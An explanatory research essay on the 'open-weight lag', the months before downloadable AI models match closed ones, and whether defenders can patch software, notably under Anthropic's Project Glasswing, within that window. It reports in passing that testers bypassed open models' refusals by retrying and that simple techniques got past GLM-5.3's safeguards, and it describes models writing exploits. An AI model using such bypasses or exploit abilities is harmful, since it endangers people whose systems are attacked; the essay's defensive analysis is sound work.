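# Is the open-weight lag long enough for defenders to adapt?

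## Why the open-weight lag is treated as preparation time

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights are published, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The weights, or trained parameters, are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weight model isn't necessarily open source, since most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private. A closed model is available only through its developer's own service, where the developer can monitor and restrict its use or withdraw the model.

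The most capable models have so far been closed, and open-weight models of similar ability have followed some months later. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model first showing an ability and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag for hacking skills at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in models whose developers can still control who uses them, so many people treat the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

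### Why nobody can undo a release

If users find a way round a closed model's safeguards, the developer can correct the problem for everyone at once by changing the service. A developer who publishes the weights permanently loses this ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the evidence on advanced AI, hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual misusers. More determined people can find a copy that someone else saved or reposted. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make people switch to it.

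Safeguards inside the weights are weak protection too. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a user who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by trying again. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data looks more promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates it ten times as effective against later tampering as safeguards added after training. Filtering may also remove some useful abilities, and it is still uncertain how well any of these techniques stands up to real attackers.

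The same openness also benefits users, who can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without fear that a provider will change or retire it. Some of those users are defenders. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a release can therefore strengthen a society's defences, but it lowers the overall risk only if defences spread faster than open models improve and attackers get hold of them.

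### From "critical period" to "adaptation buffer"

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) made an early version of the argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, starting from the falling cost of training. They note that training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper training lets more people reach a given level of performance, but it also lets the biggest spenders reach a higher one. Those spenders therefore keep discovering new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and everyone else reaches them later. Pilz and colleagues called the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users a "critical period" for building defences, and warned that publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities immediately.

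*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) discusses what to do with that period. It distinguishes measures that change which AI abilities exist and who has them from measures that reduce the damage from an ability, taking its spread as given. The second kind is adaptation, in the same sense as adapting to climate change as opposed to cutting emissions. The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, or plant false documents on its servers so that a successful thief gains less. These measures take time, which is partly why the paper recommends that developers release models in stages.

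The term in common use now comes from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. She was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models out of malicious hands indefinitely, much as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. Toner objects that governments can monitor the frontier, meaning the best models at any moment, because reaching it takes enormous computing clusters. But someone who wants to attack a power grid needs only a model with a fixed level of ability, and the cost of building that model keeps dropping. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anybody who owns a plot of land.

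Toner proposed treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Society can lengthen it by delaying the open release, or by forecasting the ability clearly and starting to prepare sooner. Toner acknowledged that the buffer may still prove too short, or the necessary changes too hard to make in time.

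By the summer of 2026 the idea had spread well beyond policy essays. AISI wrote that the gap gives cyber defenders with access to the best closed systems "preparation time". Anthropic had by then given its Mythos model to a small group of organisations under Project Glasswing so they could fix their software first. In August OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* referred to a "limited window", and its president, Greg Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*, urged companies to start preparing at once because open-weight models were only a few months behind.

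Even people who accept most of the argument have good reasons for caution. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, point out that a delay protects people only if someone uses it. They cite China's experience with Covid-19, where strict controls gave the country two years, but too few elderly people got vaccinated and a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended. Holding models back also delays their benefits and makes developers' claims about them harder to check. Commey (2026) raises a different worry in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical study of release policies. Restricting a model delays only those who have no other way to get something similar. If a state agency can get an equivalent by stealing or copying and a small hospital cannot, the restriction may delay the hospital more than the agency.

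### Putting the window and the defence in the same units

To test the argument on real cases, both sides have to be in months. The lead time of a defence is the time it takes from the decision to begin until it protects a stated share of those at risk. Against it stands the preparation window, the time defenders can use. The window consists of the lag, plus any early start that defenders made before the closed model showed the ability, plus the delay between the open model's release and attackers' actual use of it. Subtracting the window from the lead time gives the exposure:

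$$\text{exposure} = \text{lead time} - (\text{early start} + \text{lag} + \text{adoption delay})$$

For example, a defence might need 18 months. If nobody starts early, the lag is 6 months, and attackers need 2 more months to adopt the open model, the window is 0 + 6 + 2 = 8 months. The exposure is then 18 − 8 = 10 months, during which attackers have the ability and the defence is not yet in place. An exposure of zero or less means the defence is ready in time. If defenders instead spent four months after the capability was shown arguing about whether to act, their early start would be −4 months and the exposure 14 months.

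The adoption delay is probably the hardest of these terms to estimate. Price is unlikely to hold attackers back for long. AISI estimated that one run of a simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, against $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, the closed model that got about as far. The need for skill and organisation may slow attackers more.

The lag can also overstate the window, because some attackers do not have to wait for a public release. They may steal a closed model's weights, buy access through intermediaries, or train a model of their own on a closed model's outputs, a technique known as distillation. Commey treats both the defence and the attackers' substitute as arriving at random times and derives the probability that the defence comes first, within a window of τ years:

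$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish and λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, both per year. If the defence takes two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ = 4), a one-year window gives defenders about an 11% chance of finishing in time, and even an unlimited window would barely raise it. If the defence takes about five months and attackers need just over a year, the same one-year window gives about 70%. These values are illustrative, not measured, but they show that a year can help defenders a great deal or hardly at all. The simple subtraction fits best for the many attackers who have no other way to get the capability and must wait until they can download the weights.

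### Partial coverage, repeated windows and forecasts

Defences spread gradually, but the subtraction counts a defence as missing until the day it is complete. Coverage is the share of the systems or people at risk that a defence protects at a given date. Suppose the 18-month defence is meant to reach 95% of those at risk, and it has already reached 60% by month 8, when the attacks begin. Over the ten months of exposure, the unprotected share then falls from 40% to 5%. A defence has a different lead time for each level of coverage, so a lead time means little unless the coverage is given too.

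Who gets protection first also matters. Ee and Kraprayoon would start with cloud and security companies, whose tools protect many customers at once, and with the operators of water, power, transport and communications. Hospitals, ports and small utilities often lack the staff to install new tools, even when they are given them. Attackers can choose their targets, so the few organizations left unprotected may draw more than their share of attacks. Immunity to an infectious disease can have the opposite effect, because each immune person may also protect others.

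A harder problem is that the frontier keeps moving. Pilz and colleagues describe a dangerous ability X that spreads from the largest developers to everyone else while those developers are already discovering ability Y. Suppose that closed models show a new dangerous ability every six months, that the window is eight months each time, and that each ability needs its own 18-month defence:

| Ability | Closed model shows it | Attackers use it through an open model | Its own defence is ready |
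|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 0 | month 8 | month 18 |
| B | month 6 | month 14 | month 24 |
| C | month 12 | month 20 | month 30 |

Every defence is ten months late, and if the pattern continues, attackers will always have at least one ability without a defence from month 8 onward. A defence that takes longer to build than the window lasts will always be late for the ability it was built against, but it may be in time for later abilities if it also works against them. If the defence begun at month 0 worked against all three abilities, it would be ten months late for A, four months late for B and two months early for C.

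A software patch is usually a one-off defence, because it removes one flaw that an attacker could use, and the next model may find another. A general defence removes a whole class of flaws. For example, the US defence research agency DARPA funds a project, TRACTOR, to translate old programs from the language C into Rust, with the aim of eliminating flaws in how programs handle memory. Brockman hopes for something similar from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a given security property. In biology, Toner mentions a universal flu vaccine, antiviral drugs that work on many viruses, and stocks of protective equipment.

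General defences do not solve everything. Toner worries that several new threats could arrive together, and that new techniques could suddenly make already released models much better at hacking. In the second case there would be no lag, and only work defenders had already done would help.

Defenders can start preparing before a capability arrives if they trust a forecast of it. In December 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that its models' scores on hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, and that the company expected the trend to continue. The following April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Anyone who acted on the December forecast had about four months' head start. Toner judged in 2025 that forecasts that AI would help novices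 make known pathogens were already clear enough to act on. But a forecast can be wrong about the ability or the date, and defenders who acted on it will then have spent money on the wrong defence. An early start therefore depends on whether the people who control budgets believe the forecast.

### Why patches, medicines, rules and standards are the yardsticks

People who propose uses for the window keep naming the same measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists finding and patching vulnerabilities, reporting cyber incidents, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment for use against a disease or a biological attack), and setting technical standards. Toner's list overlaps heavily.

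These measures also produce dated records. A software company publishes a patch on a known day, and researchers can count how many machines have it weeks or years later. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users' machines is called the patch gap, and it matters because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Vaccines have approval dates and dose counts, laws have dates of passage and entry into force, and standards have publication dates and adoption rates. The causes of delay also differ. Patches are delayed because millions of separate owners have to install them, vaccines because they need trials and factories, laws because they need consultation and legislators' approval, and standards because organisations have to replace equipment that still works.

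Past lead times are an imperfect guide because most come from defenders who did not have today's AI, which could shorten some of the steps considerably. Ee and Kraprayoon judge that AI has so far sped up the discovery of flaws much more than the development of patches, which people still have to test so that a fix does not break the systems it is meant to protect.

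## How long the lag is

Researchers measure the open-weight lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a test and finding the date when a closed model first scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when the Chinese developer Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, had reached that level 64 days earlier, so the lag was about two months.

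Other recent estimates are longer, up to about ten months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of test, and some comes from how people count the lag.

### How to count

The lag should be measured to the date the developer publishes the weights, which may be later than the model's launch. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights. Measuring to the launch would have given a lag of 52 days.

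A lag measured this way is also the shortest wait for any ability the new open-weight model adds. Suppose closed models score 50 in January, 60 in April and 70 in July, while every open-weight model stays below 50 until September, when a developer publishes the weights of one that scores 70. The lag at the top score is two months, but abilities that need a score of 60 took five months to become downloadable, and those that need 50 took eight. A defender worried about a particular ability may therefore have had more time than the lag at the top score.

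The length of the lag depends on what counts as a match. To allow for noise in test scores, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, re-estimates the models' scores many times from random resamples of the test results. It counts an open model as matching a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Under this rule, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. The lag grew to six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's. The looser rule is safer for planning defences, because a model that is probably a little worse may still be good enough for an attacker.

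### General ability

The four-month figure comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In October 2025 Epoch AI had used the same index to estimate an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it reported as about three, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot. In the summer of 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was tied with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. On the index that Raschka used, the same Llama model was 71 days behind when it came out.

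The May 2026 estimate is an average over every day since 1 January, so it includes the waits between one leading open model and the next. The lag grows during those waits. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had appeared. A Mozilla report also gave a lag of four months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

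Several other flagship models in Raschka's comparison were two to six months behind at release. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. An attacker has no reason to wait for an American model, so the Chinese models' lag determines how long defenders have to adapt.

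Writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one index cannot cover several years, because developers stop caring about a test once models do well on it. They divide the history into the eras of early scaling, reasoning models and, now, agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. They chose tests for each era, ran most of them themselves, and measured how long open models took to match the closed models that began the era. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

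Even a carefully chosen set of tests can miss something that users notice. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis tests, but the firm's staff preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better tools and partly to the limits of standard AI tests.

### Hacking

The estimate of four to seven months that AISI published in July 2026 rests on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each on a skill such as finding a flaw, attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need:

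- 18 tasks for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security
- 25 for an apprentice with roughly one to three years' experience
- 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years
- 8 for an expert with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, so it lagged by four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by five months.

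The second test is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker has to complete 32 steps, starting with scouting the network, then stealing passwords and moving between machines, and finally taking data out. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier.

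AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has only a few such simulations. When a run stalls, it is also unclear whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long task. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It put the lag at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, based on tests it did not publish at the time.

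The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result the same month. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, which again puts it about four months behind. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed program and the patch, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, GPT-5.5 earned 41%, and Mythos Preview earned 57%. A model four months behind can score less than half as well as the frontier if the frontier has moved quickly in those months.

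CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Step 17 is less than halfway in practice, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed. Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack at least once. It scored 32.2% overall in the joint assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

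By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, with a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI had cautioned in July that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that by late September GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own.

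Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by removing cyberattack material from the training data before it published the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement.

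The filtered model was still the strongest open-weight model at hacking that AISI had tested. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 represented the closed frontier of June 2026, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was four to five months behind when its weights came out. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same since July, while open-weight models had become better at hacking. Nobody has published how much the filtering lengthened the lag, but the effect was probably not large, given how much of its score the model kept.

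### Why the same model gets different lags

GLM-5.2 is the best-documented example of how much the answer depends on the test. Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026, and its lag ranges from two months to nearly seven:

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding comparison | between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
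| Combined hacking tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Combined tests of all abilities (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Agent tasks (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

Easy tests make the lag look shorter, because scores can't separate the good models when they all get nearly every question right. On a set of advanced school mathematics problems in the CAISI assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, slightly above Opus 4.8 and slightly below GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

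PortBench is also private, meaning that developers cannot see its questions, and this seems to make a large difference to the measured lag. In the spring of 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months on eight private benchmarks, but by only 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. Each lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open model passing it. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. It suggests that their developers tune them harder to the public ones, so its own four-month estimate is probably too short.

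The private figures may overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often rent open models from outside hosts, some of which run the models badly, and this can lower the models' scores. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests, which would raise closed models' scores. The gap between public and private results is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

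Long tasks tend to lengthen the lag as well, as the simulated network attack suggests. Small differences in reliability add up over many steps. If a model completes each of 32 steps with a probability of 98%, and each step is independent of the others, it completes all of them with probability

$$0.98^{32} \approx 0.52$$

At 95% per step the result is only 0.19. In a real attack a model can often retry a failed step, but the example still shows how two models with nearly equal scores on short tasks can differ widely on a long one. The security company Irregular supports this explanation in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which found that Kimi K3 lagged more in reliability and efficiency over long operations than in basic knowledge. On one of Irregular's suites of long tasks, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved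 some of the tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had solved some by the summer.

It is unclear whether open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in other abilities. Epoch estimates a lag of four months for general ability and six to seven for hacking, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was also further behind on AISI's networks than on a general index. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was six months behind overall and four on hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at hacking. An American official had accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of Anthropic's models. If that is true, the copied model would probably be weakest where the original refuses to answer, and closed models refuse many hacking requests. This explanation is a guess, and it would not account for CAISI's result.

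Open models can lag by a similar amount in other abilities. They were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its studies.

### Unreleased models and home computers

All these estimates start from a closed model that outsiders could test, but developers have the ability earlier. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable. An ability that reached open models six months after a public release might therefore have existed for ten months or more.

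Those extra months help defenders only if the developer tells them what is coming or gives them the model early. In the subtraction that compares a defence with its window, those months count towards the early start, not the lag. Limited releases, such as that of Mythos Preview, also complicate the count. Raschka includes only closed models that the public can use, so the count starts late for an ability first shown in a limited release.

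An ability takes longer to reach a computer that someone might have at home, because the largest open-weight models need several expensive server chips. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier closed models within a year of the closed models' release. That year includes the open-weight lag, so if the lag is four months, the extra delay is at most about eight months.

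This delay offers limited protection because anyone can rent server chips by the hour and use them to run an attack cheaply. It probably matters most for attackers who fear that a rented machine would leave a trail, or who want to run a model inside a network they have already broken into.

### Biology

There is no solid estimate of the lag for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon. The closest is from SaferAI, a non-profit that tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 and found it "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article gives no exact number of months and no separate result for biology.

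Refusals make such a figure hard to get. In SaferAI's tests, Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that the testers could not finish the hacking benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. Without a score for the closed model, nobody can say when it first reached a given level. Evaluators can avoid this problem if the developer gives them a version with fewer safeguards. CAISI used such versions in its capability tests of several American models.

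CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 recorded how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models, but that is weak evidence of how much it knows. CAISI also tested scientific reasoning, but combined biology, physics and chemistry in one score. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields.

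The general lag of about four months is therefore a reasonable but weak starting point for written biological knowledge. The results on long hacking tasks suggest that the lag could be longer for help with a long laboratory project. An attacker would also need materials and practical skill, so the delay between downloading a model and using it may be much longer in biology than in hacking.

### Where the longer estimates come from

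Estimates of 12 to 18 months describe the first years of modern chatbots reasonably well. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2, released about 14 months later, as the first open-weight model to catch up with it. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 on Epoch's index and GPT-4 scored 126, a difference too small to be significant. Cloutier and colleagues say the gap first closed with the release of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. They also say that the catch-up time has halved with each era. It was 8.5 months for reasoning models, which implies about 17 months for the era before.

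Current data do not support a lag that long. The highest recent estimate is 8 to 10 months, on private benchmarks, and most are below seven. Adding the four to seven months that a model may spend inside the developer before release could bring the total to 12 to 17 months. But that total counts from when the developer first had the ability, and most defenders would not know about it until release.

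The lag could lengthen again if closed developers made a breakthrough that others found hard to copy, or if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights. It could also shrink. If it halved again, open models would match the first model of the next era in under three months. But that projection is based on three eras, and the last drop was not quite a halving if one uses GPT-5.2's lag of six months. Choosing the starting model for each era also involves judgement.

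The lag has recently narrowed on some measures and grown on others. AISI found that the hacking lag narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, while the general lag on Epoch AI's index grew from three months to four. In the spring 2026 comparison, the lag on both public and private benchmarks was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

The estimates for DeepSeek-R1 are a good reason not to read too much into these trends. By Raschka's measure, the model was 130 days behind at release. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the reasoning era, it still scored 12 points below OpenAI's o1, and an updated version didn't close the gap until May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out. Two reasonable methods can differ by a factor of two on the same model, which is more than most of the year-to-year changes.

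### Three reference windows

A single average would hide this uncertainty, so it makes more sense to compare each defence with a short, a middle and a long window. The last column shows how each window would affect a defence that takes 12 months, if nobody starts early and attackers use the open model at once.

| Window | Lag | Basis | Exposure of a 12-month defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 months | Epoch AI's general index; hacking tests of GLM-5.2 by AISI and CAISI | 8 months |
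| Middle | 7 months | AISI's simulated network attack; the upper end of Epoch's cyber estimate | 5 months |
| Long | 18 months | the slow catch-up of 2023 and 2024, rounded up | none, ready 6 months early |

The lag can be shorter than the short window, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind on a general index. The middle window fits hacking best, because a real intrusion is more like the long simulated attack than a set of short puzzles. The long window is deliberately generous. A defence that needs more than 18 months would have been late even at the pace of 2023, unless defenders started early or attackers were slow to use the new model.

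## Project Glasswing: finding and fixing flaws before open models caught up

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its best hacking model so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. The programme is the clearest deliberate use of the open-weight lag so far. Anthropic announced it and the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and withheld the model from general release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Less than five months later, anyone could download an open-weight model with roughly similar skill at writing exploits.

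By then Mythos Preview had flagged about 26,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and its maintainers had patched a few hundred. Companies with paid security staff fixed their own code much faster. AI had made it quick to find flaws, but most of the remaining work still needed people, and open-source projects had too few.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic had both models write exploits for an old version of Firefox, using flaws in its JavaScript engine that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, and in 29 more cases it gained control of the processor's registers, which is a step short of a full exploit.

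Anthropic first gave the model to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, the security company CrowdStrike and the bank JPMorgan Chase (Fortune, 2026). By late May, about 50 had access. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, describes this scan as the work of the last few months, so it probably began before the announcement and gave defenders a small early start.

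Some security experts doubt that Mythos was exceptional. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that it finds flaws better than other models do. Aspen Digital (2026), a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, cites the researcher Niels Provos, who reproduced findings of Mythos with two older Claude models. He ran them in a harness, which is software that gives a model tools and memory and organises its work. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes another objection, that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests.

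If older models can find the same flaws with a good harness, some attackers didn't need to wait for a new open-weight model, and defenders may have had less time to find flaws than the release dates suggest. The evidence for a real jump in capability is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws, because both Claude models in the Firefox experiment started from the same flaws.

### How long the window lasted

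Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company considered the model capable enough to justify holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access in the meantime, much as in Glasswing.

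Z.ai's two-week hold puts the release of the weights at about 28 August. That makes the window from Mythos Preview to a downloadable GLM-5.3 about 143 days, or 4.7 months, including the 14 days of the hold.

This assumes that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test built from 41 real Chrome flaws. CAISI (2026) had recorded 57% for Mythos Preview. Different organisations ran the two tests, possibly with different settings, so a gap of three points means little.

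The same test suggests that open models had not yet caught up in July. In tests that Anthropic described in May, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, meaning that it could make the target run any code it chose. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models in July, achieved this on none. Kimi K3's safeguards do not explain the result, since NIST reported that they never stopped it from attempting to develop exploits.

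On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. They cited a CAISI assessment, published on 17 September, that found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. They also reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has a commercial reason to stress this contrast. But Z.ai had acknowledged that it would lose control of the model once it published the weights.

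Open-weight models lag further behind in tests of longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Epoch's cyber index also shows a longer lag of six to seven months. The 4.7-month figure is therefore best read as the window for writing exploits, and attackers may have had to wait longer for a model that could run a whole intrusion reliably.

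Closed models had also improved by August. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and it scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. Defenders with the best closed model still had an advantage in writing exploits, which helps them judge which flaws are dangerous, but at least on CyberGym they had no advantage in finding flaws.

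### From a finding to a patch

A flaw in an open-source project normally passes through four stages:

1. Mythos Preview reads the code, flags a possible flaw and estimates how severe it is.
2. Someone at Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists.
3. Anthropic sends a detailed private report to the project's maintainers, the people responsible for the code.
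4. The maintainers design, test and publish a patch.

By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094 (62.4%). Aspen Digital treats all 1,587 as serious, which overstates the number of confirmed serious flaws by almost half. If 62.4% of the 4,450 unchecked flaws are also serious, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in total.

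Far fewer had reached a maintainer. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that, as of that date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of them, or 6%. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity.

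The human check in the second stage, which Anthropic calls the slowest step, was one cause of the delay. Some maintainers had asked to receive findings without this check, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 that way, apparently about 70% of the 1,596 reports. These findings reached maintainers sooner, but the maintainers had to work out for themselves which ones were real.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches:

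- Under the usual convention, a finder keeps a flaw private for 90 days while the owner fixes it, and most of that time remained.
- Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic could have missed their patches.
- The reports were adding to the work of people who already had too much.

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, partly because other people were flooding them with poor AI-generated reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down.

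A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, much less than the 143-day window. But that average includes only flaws that already had a patch, which in May were the ones maintainers had fixed quickly. It is also the time for one flaw. A project that can handle one serious flaw every two weeks would fix about ten during the window, even if it received a hundred reports on the first day.

Some of the early patches mattered a great deal, which a simple count of patches doesn't show. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices, and built an exploit that could forge security certificates. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The wolfSSL maintainers had fixed their code by 22 May, but each device still needed the update.

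### How much maintainers had fixed when the window closed

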